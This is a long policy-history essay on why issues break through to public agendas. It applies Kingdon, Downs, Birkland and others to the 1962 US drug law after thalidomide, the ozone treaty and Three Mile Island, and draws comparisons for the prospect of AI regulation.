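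A later paper by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), found similar distributions in many Western democracies. They attribute the pattern to friction. Politicians can attend to only a few things, and rules such as the need for majorities in two chambers hold back change, so pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance. The budget figures fit this account but do not prove it, because wars and recessions also cause sudden jumps in spending. The figures also can't be used to predict which programme will jump next, or when. Their main implication for AI is that several years without a major safety law are poor evidence that one will never pass.

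### Why some disasters matter and others do not

Many bursts of attention follow a disaster. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. Its harm must be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

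The timing matters because the people in charge usually hear about a problem first, so they can prepare an explanation, fix the problem quietly or describe it as minor. When a tanker hits a reef and the pictures are on television that evening, they lose this advantage, and groups that have been losing the argument now have evidence that everyone can see. In Schattschneider's terms, the event widens the scope of the conflict by drawing in the public, which those groups would otherwise have had to do themselves.

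Birkland found that events have more effect when an organised community is ready to use them. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts and advocates, and Congress discussed relief after them more than it discussed reducing future damage. In a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, he added that after an event some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it.

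The oil tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s without agreeing on a law, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill had many of the features that Birkland identifies in his comparison: pictures of oil-covered birds, existing bills, and environmental groups that knew what they wanted. There was also a company to blame. Deborah Stone, in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), argued that people treat a misfortune as a political problem when they come to see it as the result of human action instead of fate. For example, a hurricane is a natural event, but the damage can be partly the result of a decision to allow houses on the beach.

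Birkland and Schwaeble (2019) caution in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, so we cannot predict from an accident alone whether a law will follow.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

The American drug law of 1962 shows how the models work together and where they fall short. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on drug prices in December 1959. At the time, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and could start selling it after a fixed period unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof of effectiveness and weakened drug patents to lower prices. In June 1962, Kennedy administration officials and the staff of senators on the Judiciary Committee met without Kefauver and removed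 much of the bill's content, after which it seemed likely to fail.

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Grünenthal had sold since 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It injured around 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom were born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. But the American company that wanted to sell it had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected American births.

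For more than seven months after the withdrawal, the disaster did little to advance Kefauver's bill. Then his staff took Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz, a reporter at the Washington Post, which put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. The administration now backed stronger rules. The Senate passed a bill 78 to 0 on 23 August, and Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October. The law no longer included the patent provisions, but it required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

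Kefauver was losing in a closed room and won after the public became involved, as Schattschneider's model predicts. The issue's image also changed from the price of medicines to injured babies, and the decision moved from a few senators and officials to the whole Senate and the president. Kingdon's model explains why the remedy fit the problem oddly. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA had already stopped it under the old law, but the bill that was ready required proof of effectiveness, so that became law. Speed also mattered, because Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba twelve days after the signing, and a drug bill still waiting for his signature would have had to compete with the threat of nuclear war.

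Other parts of the theory fit the thalidomide case less well. American officials and some specialists knew about the injuries long before most of the public did, so the case did not meet Birkland's condition of simultaneous discovery until a newspaper and a senator's staff in effect created the event. De Vries and Hobolt's account of challenger parties explains little here, because no party can gain much over its rivals from a unanimous vote. Kefauver had, however, twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination without the support of party leaders. Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that the agency's officials had been asking for evidence of effectiveness during the 1950s. Part of the law confirmed what the agency was already doing, so a history that starts with the disaster overstates the disaster's effect.

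The comparison with West Germany is more persuasive than the American story alone. West Germany had the most victims of any country. It tightened its rules in 1964 but did not require companies to prove safety and effectiveness before approval until a 1976 law. The United States had very few victims and acted within three months of the front-page story. The two countries differed in many ways; for example, the United States already had a strong drug agency. Still, if the amount of harm mattered most, West Germany should have moved first.

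### Do the models predict anything?

Critics object that these models can explain any outcome after the fact. If a law follows a disaster, a window was open. If no law follows, the window was closed or the entrepreneur was not skilful enough. The language of streams, windows and waves fits the thalidomide case, but it could fit almost any other case too. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn that people can mistake a metaphor for a model, which can hold back the development of testable theories.

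Some of Kingdon's followers have replied by making his terms more precise. *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), by Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer, turned the framework into explicit hypotheses. One is that a window is more likely to open when a problem puts a policymaker's re-election at risk. A researcher can check for that risk before knowing whether a law passed. The national mood is harder to assess in advance, since politicians judge it partly by whether similar proposals are succeeding.

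The choice of cases is another weakness. Researchers like to study famous laws, and almost every famous law had an energetic supporter and a dramatic moment. Thousands of forgotten bills may have had them too. Even if 90 of 100 successful laws followed a visible disaster, we couldn't tell how much disasters matter without knowing how many led to nothing. The best studies avoid this problem by counting every case of a certain kind. Peters and Hogwood used all the organisational changes they could find over five decades, the budget researchers used ordinary years as well as dramatic ones, and Birkland included disasters that changed very little. Their results are more trustworthy than any single history, but they describe general patterns and don't show when a particular issue will break through.

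The most serious problem remains that the models' predictions are vague. Downs gave no length for any of his stages, so an issue that stays prominent for five years could be an exception to his cycle or a slow example of it. Baumgartner and Jones expect large changes to be rare and sudden, so their theory cannot predict when one will happen. The models can reasonably be used to judge which circumstances make a breakthrough more likely, but not to forecast that AI will become a mass issue in a given year.

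### Six conditions to look for

The models also concern somewhat different outcomes, since some mainly explain attention and others legislation. A fair test has to record the two separately, and to judge whether each condition was present without relying on how the story ended. Taken together, the models suggest six conditions:

1. A visible event. Something happens suddenly that the public can see and that officials cannot explain away in advance. A gradual rise in a statistic is weaker, and an expert warning is weaker still.
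2. A simple causal story. An ordinary person can say in a sentence or two what causes the harm, and most experts do not dispute it.
3. Someone to blame. The story leads to a company, an agency or a group of people who could have acted differently.
4. A ready remedy. A specific proposal existed before attention arrived, and its cost is low enough for politicians to accept.
5. An entrepreneur with a motive. A politician, official or organisation stands to gain from pushing the subject and has the access to do it.
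6. Weak or divided opponents. Those who would pay for the remedy are few, disagree with each other, or can make money from the change.

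## Why did the ozone layer become a public cause and end in a treaty?

The ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, two chemists warned that common industrial chemicals were destroying the layer. The United States banned most spray cans that used them in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the chemicals worldwide, although scientists had not yet confirmed what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. People who want governments to act on AI before a catastrophe therefore often look to this case.

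### The spray-can boycott

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as a safe replacement for the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and solvents, and above all to push out the contents of spray cans. CFCs passed every standard safety test, but nobody had considered what they might do in the upper atmosphere.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and is then free to destroy more. A single chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk by Albritton, a US government scientist who advised the treaty's negotiators. In 1971,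 researchers had estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

The paper got little publicity until September 1974, when its results were presented at a large chemistry conference (Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*). An executive of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". But *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. They gave up very little by doing so, because shops already sold roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane.

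In 1977, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency did not have to prove harm. The following year it banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use, so the ban noticeably reduced global emissions.

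Europe had the same research, but its public was fairly indifferent and most governments settled for voluntary codes. The contrast suggests that public concern helped bring about the American ban, though there were other differences. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and American law let regulators act on weaker evidence than European law did, as Militello (2019) points out in *The Battle of Montreal*.

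Attention then faded, much as Downs's cycle predicts. Global emissions levelled off until about 1983, and the problem seemed to be going away. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The ban survived, but industry was using more CFCs for other purposes, and global production began to rise again by several per cent a year.

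### The treaty came before the proof

The dates do not support the conventional account, in which the science became certain, the public demanded action and governments then negotiated a treaty. Dialogue Earth also challenges this account, but *The ozone story* (2015) gives a similar one, reporting that the stalemate between scientists and industry ended only after the discovery of the Antarctic hole and "irrefutable" evidence.

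In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna signed a convention on ozone research. They also passed a resolution setting 1987 as the target for a binding protocol, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). The paper that announced the ozone hole appeared two months later, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes. In it, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the hole because their software rejected such low readings as errors.

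The ozone hole was alarming, but existing models had not predicted it, and it might have had natural causes. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate that during the talks most scientists had considered the hole an anomaly. Measurements elsewhere were also disputed. Albritton recalled that scientists had not agreed on the hole or the global trend, so neither was part of the official case for the treaty.

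That case rested on model predictions that the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year. Freezing emissions would limit the average loss, but the models still predicted losses of 4% at the latitude of Madrid and up to 7% at the latitude of Helsinki, well outside the natural range.

Twenty-four countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. On the same day, a NASA research plane flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole and recorded chlorine monoxide rising to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply, according to the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988). Scientists announced the expedition's first results about two weeks later. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and Benedick considered the role of CFCs beyond dispute from then on. A later assessment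 by the United Nations Environment Programme listed the evidence linking the hole to man-made chlorine among the findings made since the signing.

Historians still disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Militello thinks the British paper had a negligible effect on the negotiations, while Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, thinks the hole focused policymakers' attention and made the problem seem more urgent. The hole could have made governments act faster without being part of the formal argument. But its effect is impossible to isolate because, between 1985 and 1987, CFC production was also growing, a major scientific assessment appeared and American industry changed its position.

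### Who pushed for the treaty?

Public pressure was less direct in the 1980s than during the boycott. Shoppers could give up spray cans, but the CFCs in refrigerators and electronics were much harder to avoid. In November 1986, the US government proposed a freeze followed by cuts that would eventually eliminate nearly all CFCs. The European Community wanted only a freeze. The protocol was a compromise that required a freeze at 1986 levels and a 50% cut by 1999.

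In 1987, opponents of regulation within the Reagan administration nearly reversed the American position. They argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong controls, and Reagan decided to back them. Public opinion mattered here mainly because it made the opponents' argument embarrassing.

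Haas credits the ozone treaty to an "epistemic community", a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed for action. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he concluded that the network mattered most through its influence on the US government and DuPont. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) treats this as only part of the explanation. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, a 1995 review of the book on India Environment Portal, Litfin argued that influence depended on the ability to frame and interpret scientific knowledge.

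Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* emphasises scientific assessments and the treaty's capacity to adapt. But in a passage that Sunstein quotes, Parson attributes the 50% cut mainly to activist US officials who held to "an extreme negotiating position" for months. Benedick was central to that effort, yet he calls science the "indispensable element" in its success.

Scientific agreement cannot have been enough, because European governments had access to the same assessments and still resisted cuts. It does seem to have been necessary, since the American officials could hardly have held out for so long without credible science. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate, and he recalls that environmental groups generally avoided talk of apocalypse. But in 1985, when the United States emphasised a theory that ozone levels could suddenly collapse, European leaders accused it of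 "scare-mongering".

### A very good bargain

Sunstein argues that the United States supported the treaty because the benefits to Americans were much larger than the costs. The table gives the EPA's estimates in billions of 1985 dollars and the predicted ozone losses.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
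| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the treaty's benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA predicted that skin cancer would cause more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls, and that halving CFC use would reduce this to about 200,000. The estimated benefits depend on how the agency valued lives far in the future, and it may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

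The estimates also show why the United States wanted a treaty even though it would have gained by acting alone. Other countries' emissions were growing, so American cuts alone would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100.

It is less clear that these calculations decided American policy. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute within the administration in 1987, and Benedick called it a "major break". But the government had already proposed deep cuts the previous November, and the spray-can ban was nine years old. The analysis probably saved a position the government already held. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, criticised Sunstein for presenting cost-benefit analysis as the lesson of the ozone case.

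### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986, an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. DuPont supported a freeze, but in 1987 it was still telling Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", as The Oxford Scientist reports.

The word "unilateral" mattered because American producers had complained since the 1978 ban that it gave their European rivals an unfair advantage. A treaty would bind the Europeans too and create a world market for substitutes, which American companies thought they could develop first. CFCs were also not especially profitable, and DuPont had a reputation to protect. Sunstein considers all these motives plausible but says the reasons for the change remain unclear.

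Accounts also differ on how ready the substitutes were. The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* reports that DuPont had easy alternatives close at hand after a decade of research. Benedick says the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology. Readiness probably varied by use. Spray cans had needed no new invention, but electronics firms had to find other ways to clean circuit boards. AT&T, for example, announced a solvent made from citrus fruit. The treaty made such research worth funding by guaranteeing that the CFC market would shrink.

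In March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after an international panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company reversed its decision, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, also came to see a commercial opportunity in substitutes.

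The 1987 cuts soon proved too weak, as Gallagher describes in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law for Protection*. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. The protocol required regular scientific reviews, so governments could strengthen it without starting again. Environmental groups had gained influence since Montreal, and some American cities had banned food containers made of CFC foam. Governments later expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. In 2006, NASA estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would recover around 2068.

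### A hole in a shield

Self-interest helps explain why companies and governments acted, but not why ordinary people cared about an invisible gas. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that as specialised knowledge grows, each person is ignorant of more of it, and most people learn about a scientific subject only if they can easily begin to understand it and have a reason to try. In his view, the ozone layer met both conditions and global warming met neither.

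Ozone depletion was easy to understand because of what Ungar called a bridging metaphor, an image from popular culture that helps people grasp something technical. In a passage quoted in The New American's *Ozone Hole Again in the News but Minus the Alarmism*, he described a "penetration" metaphor, in which deadly rays pass through a damaged shield. *Star Trek* viewers already knew that a spaceship is in danger when its shields fail. Skin cancer gave people a reason to care, since it was a familiar disease that they could connect with a day at the beach. The result was what Ungar called a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete danger with relevance to everyday life.

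Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist who studied the ozone hole, made a similar point in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. People understood that damage to the ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. The hot American summer of 1988 raised alarm about global warming, but people were used to unusual weather, and much of the alarm faded.

Ungar's argument works better for the 1980s than for the boycott. Nobody had heard of an ozone hole when Americans gave up their spray cans, and the usual image was of a fabric slowly wearing thin. The ideas of ozone as a shield and of its loss causing cancer were already available, but Europeans could have understood them just as easily, and most showed little concern. Ozone and climate change also differed in more than imagery, since changing deodorant is no hardship, while giving up fossil fuels would affect transport,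 heating and most of industry. Comparing only these two issues cannot show whether the imagery or the ease of the change mattered more.

### How ozone scores on the six conditions

| Condition | US spray-can ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible event | No | Partly: a hole of unknown cause |
| Simple causal story | Partly: simple, but disputed | Mostly: better supported, but still a prediction |
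| Someone to blame | Yes: CFC producers | Yes: CFC producers |
| Ready remedy | Yes: other sprays and roll-ons | Mostly: cuts proposed, some substitutes missing |
| Entrepreneur with a motive | Yes: scientists, environmental groups and members of Congress | Yes: US officials and UNEP |
| Weak or divided opponents | Partly: strong lobby, but an easy switch | Yes: American and European producers split |

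The spray-can ban is more surprising than the protocol because it passed without a visible event. A warning from two chemists was enough when the danger was personal and the remedy was cheap. The protocol required more of industry, but by then the ozone hole had been discovered and the companies that might have blocked the treaty were divided.

Morrisette, in *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, calls CFCs in spray cans a major political issue of the mid-1970s. But ozone clearly passes only one of the four tests for a mass political issue, participation, and only if a boycott counts. The parties did not compete over it in 1987, when the Senate was almost unanimous and the main fight was within a Republican administration. A cause can therefore attract wide public support and produce a treaty without deciding elections.

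### Limits of the comparison with AI

Elizabeth DeSombre called the ozone case "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000). The treaty initially covered eight chemicals, and five companies in four countries dominated CFC production. A few companies also lead AI development, but AI has thousands of uses. A published model is also much easier to copy or hide than a CFC factory, since anyone with suitable computers can copy it.

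A larger difference is that AI has no substitute. Pump sprays did the same job as CFC aerosols, so consumers lost almost nothing by switching, and DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs. No company can yet offer AI with the same abilities and a guarantee that it will stay under human control. If one company developed such a system before its rivals, it might have the same reason as DuPont to support rules requiring everyone to use it.

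Grundmann calls ozone depletion a "tame" problem because the goal was clear and the solution was technical. Scientists could measure chlorine in the atmosphere and check whether it was falling towards a safe level. No instrument measures how close AI is to causing a catastrophe, and researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to more than 50%. If governments restricted AI and no catastrophe followed, they would have no comparable way to check whether the restrictions had prevented one.

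## What did the Three Mile Island accident change for nuclear power?

Americans gave up spray cans without a visible disaster, but nuclear power had one on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. US electricity companies had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident, though people often blame it for the end of reactor building in the country. The accident more clearly affected public opinion, safety rules and how companies ran their existing plants.

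### The accident and the alarm

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, but the valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the core overheated. Several years later, engineers discovered that about half of the core had melted.

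Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Walker (2004) reviews the health studies in *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident. A Columbia University team found no convincing evidence that the releases had affected cancer rates. But in 1997, University of North Carolina researchers used the same data and concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased. A University of Pittsburgh team then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and found almost no difference between actual and expected cancer deaths up to 1998. Most of the evidence points to a very small effect on cancer or none.

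The alarm was much larger. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a company that hides a near-meltdown, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. One character warns that such an accident could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable. On the third day of the real accident, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but well over 100,000 left. The Los Angeles Times (1994) suggested that driving away was probably more dangerous than staying. Residents could hardly have known that, since even the NRC's chairman, talking to colleagues, compared himself and the governor to "blind men staggering around".

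Protesters held ten demonstrations across the country on the weekend of 7–8 April. On 6 May, between 65,000 and 75,000 people marched in Washington, the largest American protest against nuclear power up to then.

### Orders had already collapsed

The figures in the table come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | US reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
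|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 |

Reactor orders fell before the 1979 accident, from 108 in the three years to 1974 to 13 in the next four. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a similar share, 40%, and concludes that the industry already had serious economic problems. The accident did not stop all construction either, and another 51 reactors received full operating licences between 1980 and 1996. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1979 to 20% in 1992.

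*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause…?* (2011), by the same two researchers, explains the slump. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, and companies planned their power stations expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%. Companies usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but in 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984.

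Interest rates also rose, peaking at about 20% around 1980. This especially hurt nuclear plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. A company that borrowed $1 billion and repaid nothing for ten years would owe about $1.6 billion at 5% interest and $3.1 billion at 12%. Some builders made matters worse by starting work with as little as 10% of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, West Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in this period.

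Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They measure its effect against a 1973 forecast of 1,000 plants by 2000. But by 1978, before the accident, the Department of Energy expected 500 at most and perhaps only 200. They therefore blame the accident for the loss of plants that the department had already stopped expecting.

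The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* makes the more plausible claim that the rules that followed the accident raised the cost of reactors already under construction. Companies had still ordered no new reactors by 2003, even though demand and interest rates had improved. The accident may have discouraged them, but so may a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition, which left investors instead of customers to pay when a plant went over budget. The accident explains none of the fall in orders before 1979, probably explains some of the later cancellations, and may have helped to prevent a recovery.

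### Had the politics already changed?

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book on American agendas, Baumgartner and Jones also date the decisive change to before the accident. They wrote that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as firmly convinced that it was dangerous. In their account, the policy monopoly that protected the industry collapsed as its image worsened and its opponents found new venues.

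The changes of venue are easy to confirm. In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a single sympathetic congressional committee oversaw it. In 1971, environmental groups won a court ruling that forced the commission to examine the environmental effects of new plants more thoroughly. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Campaigners put restrictions on the ballot in seven states in 1976.

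Nuclear power's image had changed among activists, some scientists and many journalists, but most Americans were not yet convinced that it was too dangerous. Voters rejected the restrictions in all seven states, in California by two to one. In August 1975, a Harris poll found 63% in favour of expanding nuclear power and 19% against. Public opinion moved towards the critics after the Three Mile Island accident, when the industry was already in trouble.

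*Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (Rosa and Dunlap, 1994) compiles the main poll series. Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more plants and 30% were opposed. Immediately afterwards, the public was evenly divided. Support partly recovered within months and then fell again. Walker reports an even larger change in polls by the New York Times and CBS, where approval of building more plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979 and disapproval rose from 21% to 41%. Approval of a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55% to 38%.

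After the accident, only 23% of people wanted to close all the nuclear plants, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. In polls that year on the most important problem, energy shortages ranked second to inflation, so many people who feared reactors also feared doing without them. President Jimmy Carter's advisers worried that a rival could use nuclear power against him in 1980. Jerry Brown, the governor of California, spoke at the Washington rally and then ran against Carter for the Democratic nomination, but won no states.

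The April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine had a stronger effect. It killed 31 workers within a short time and spread radioactive material across Europe. HuffPost reports that 62% of Americans then opposed building more nuclear plants, the first time a majority had done so. An ABC News–Washington Post poll put opposition at 78%.

Opposition lasted for decades, but most Americans now support nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* reports a spring 2025 Pew survey in which 59% favoured more plants, including 52% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that specialises in nuclear power, found that 77% favoured nuclear energy, but only 30% strongly favoured it.

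### New rules and a private inspector

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979, it concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. A valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, but an operator noticed in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had effectively warned other plants. The commission made 44 recommendations, mostly about training, management and communication. A proposed moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission.

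The NRC stopped issuing licences while it worked out its response. It then required better training, clearer instruments and more full-time inspectors at the plants. From August 1980, it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan for the surrounding area. This gave local governments a way to obstruct plants, because a plan needed their cooperation. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor, arguing that residents could not evacuate safely. Shoreham received its full licence in April 1989, but closed two months later without operating commercially.

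The industry also began to inspect itself, because its executives had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all. Their new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations started work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. It inspected plants, rated them and pressured the managers of poor performers, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". In 1987, the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. It closed the plant for two years, and the institute persuaded the company's board to replace its top executives.

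Safety probably improved. Walker reports that emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems and workers' exposure to radiation all declined after the mid-1980s. Plants also became more reliable, producing 58% of their maximum possible output in 1979, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration. Some of this improvement would have come with experience anyway, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the NRC's rules from those of the industry's own inspections. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress targeted the tougher enforcement in the 1990s.

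The effect on cost is harder to estimate. According to Koomey and Hultman, the shortest construction time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. They suggest that these reactors were so far along in 1979 that new rules required expensive rebuilding, while builders could more easily change the plans for later ones. They also point out that some of the extra cost was for making reactors safe, which earlier budgets had left out.

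*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This suggests that local opposition may have raised nuclear costs. If so, economic explanations and those based on protest partly describe the same thing.

### Why countries reacted differently

Austria rejected nuclear power before the accident, in November 1978, when 50.5% voted against opening the country's first nuclear power station, which was already complete. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave some of his opponents another reason to vote no. Even so, without any prior disaster, an organised movement and a referendum were enough to keep the plant from opening.

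Nuclear power was already dividing Sweden's parties and had broken up a coalition government in 1978. Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the opposition Social Democrats dropped their resistance to a referendum. The ballot in March 1980 offered three versions of a phase-out and no option to keep nuclear power permanently. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date but let companies finish the reactors they were building, for a total of twelve, of which six still run.

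In November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, about 80% of Italian voters supported repealing a law that helped the government choose sites for new nuclear plants. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

West Germany had no national referendum, but protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 and challenged the project in court. The reactor was never built. Activists from this and other movements founded the Green Party in 1980. Under proportional representation, it entered the federal parliament in 1983 with 5.6% of the vote. After Chernobyl, the much larger Social Democratic Party also backed a nuclear phase-out. The two parties formed a government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out with the industry, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

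France had large protests too, and a demonstrator died in a clash with police at a reactor site in 1977. But the government and a state-owned electricity company controlled the building programme, the courts rarely delayed it, and the voting system gave small parties few seats. After his election in 1981, the Socialist president François Mitterrand cancelled one disputed plant but continued with most of the others. By 1990, nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of French electricity.

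Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) attributed such differences between countries to how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well governments could carry them out. The French state was closed to outsiders and strong enough to finish its nuclear programme. American and West German opponents could use courts, licensing hearings and local governments to delay plants, even when they could not change national policy.

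Institutions are only part of the explanation, because France also had little coal or oil to fall back on. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power mainly through construction delays in democracies, especially those with large fossil fuel reserves. The slowdown kept older, less safe plants in use for longer, which shows that public reaction to a disaster can increase the risk of another.

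Distance from Chernobyl does not explain the differences between countries either. The Kennan Institute notes that nations closer to the site seem less affected by the memory of it, and Ukraine itself came to get more than half its electricity from nuclear power. Within Sweden, however, Mehic (2020) found in *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. The comparison allowed for each area's earlier views on nuclear power. Fallout could affect votes this way because there was an anti-nuclear party to vote for.

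### What a movement adds to an accident

An earlier American accident shows how much the existing movement mattered. In October 1966, fuel partly melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, but the accident drew little national reaction. The reactor was smaller and the damage less severe than at Three Mile Island, but there was also no national anti-nuclear movement to publicise the accident. By 1979, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group of critics, had been challenging the industry over emergency cooling for eight years. Reporters knew whom to call, and the critics could present the accident as proof of what they had been saying.

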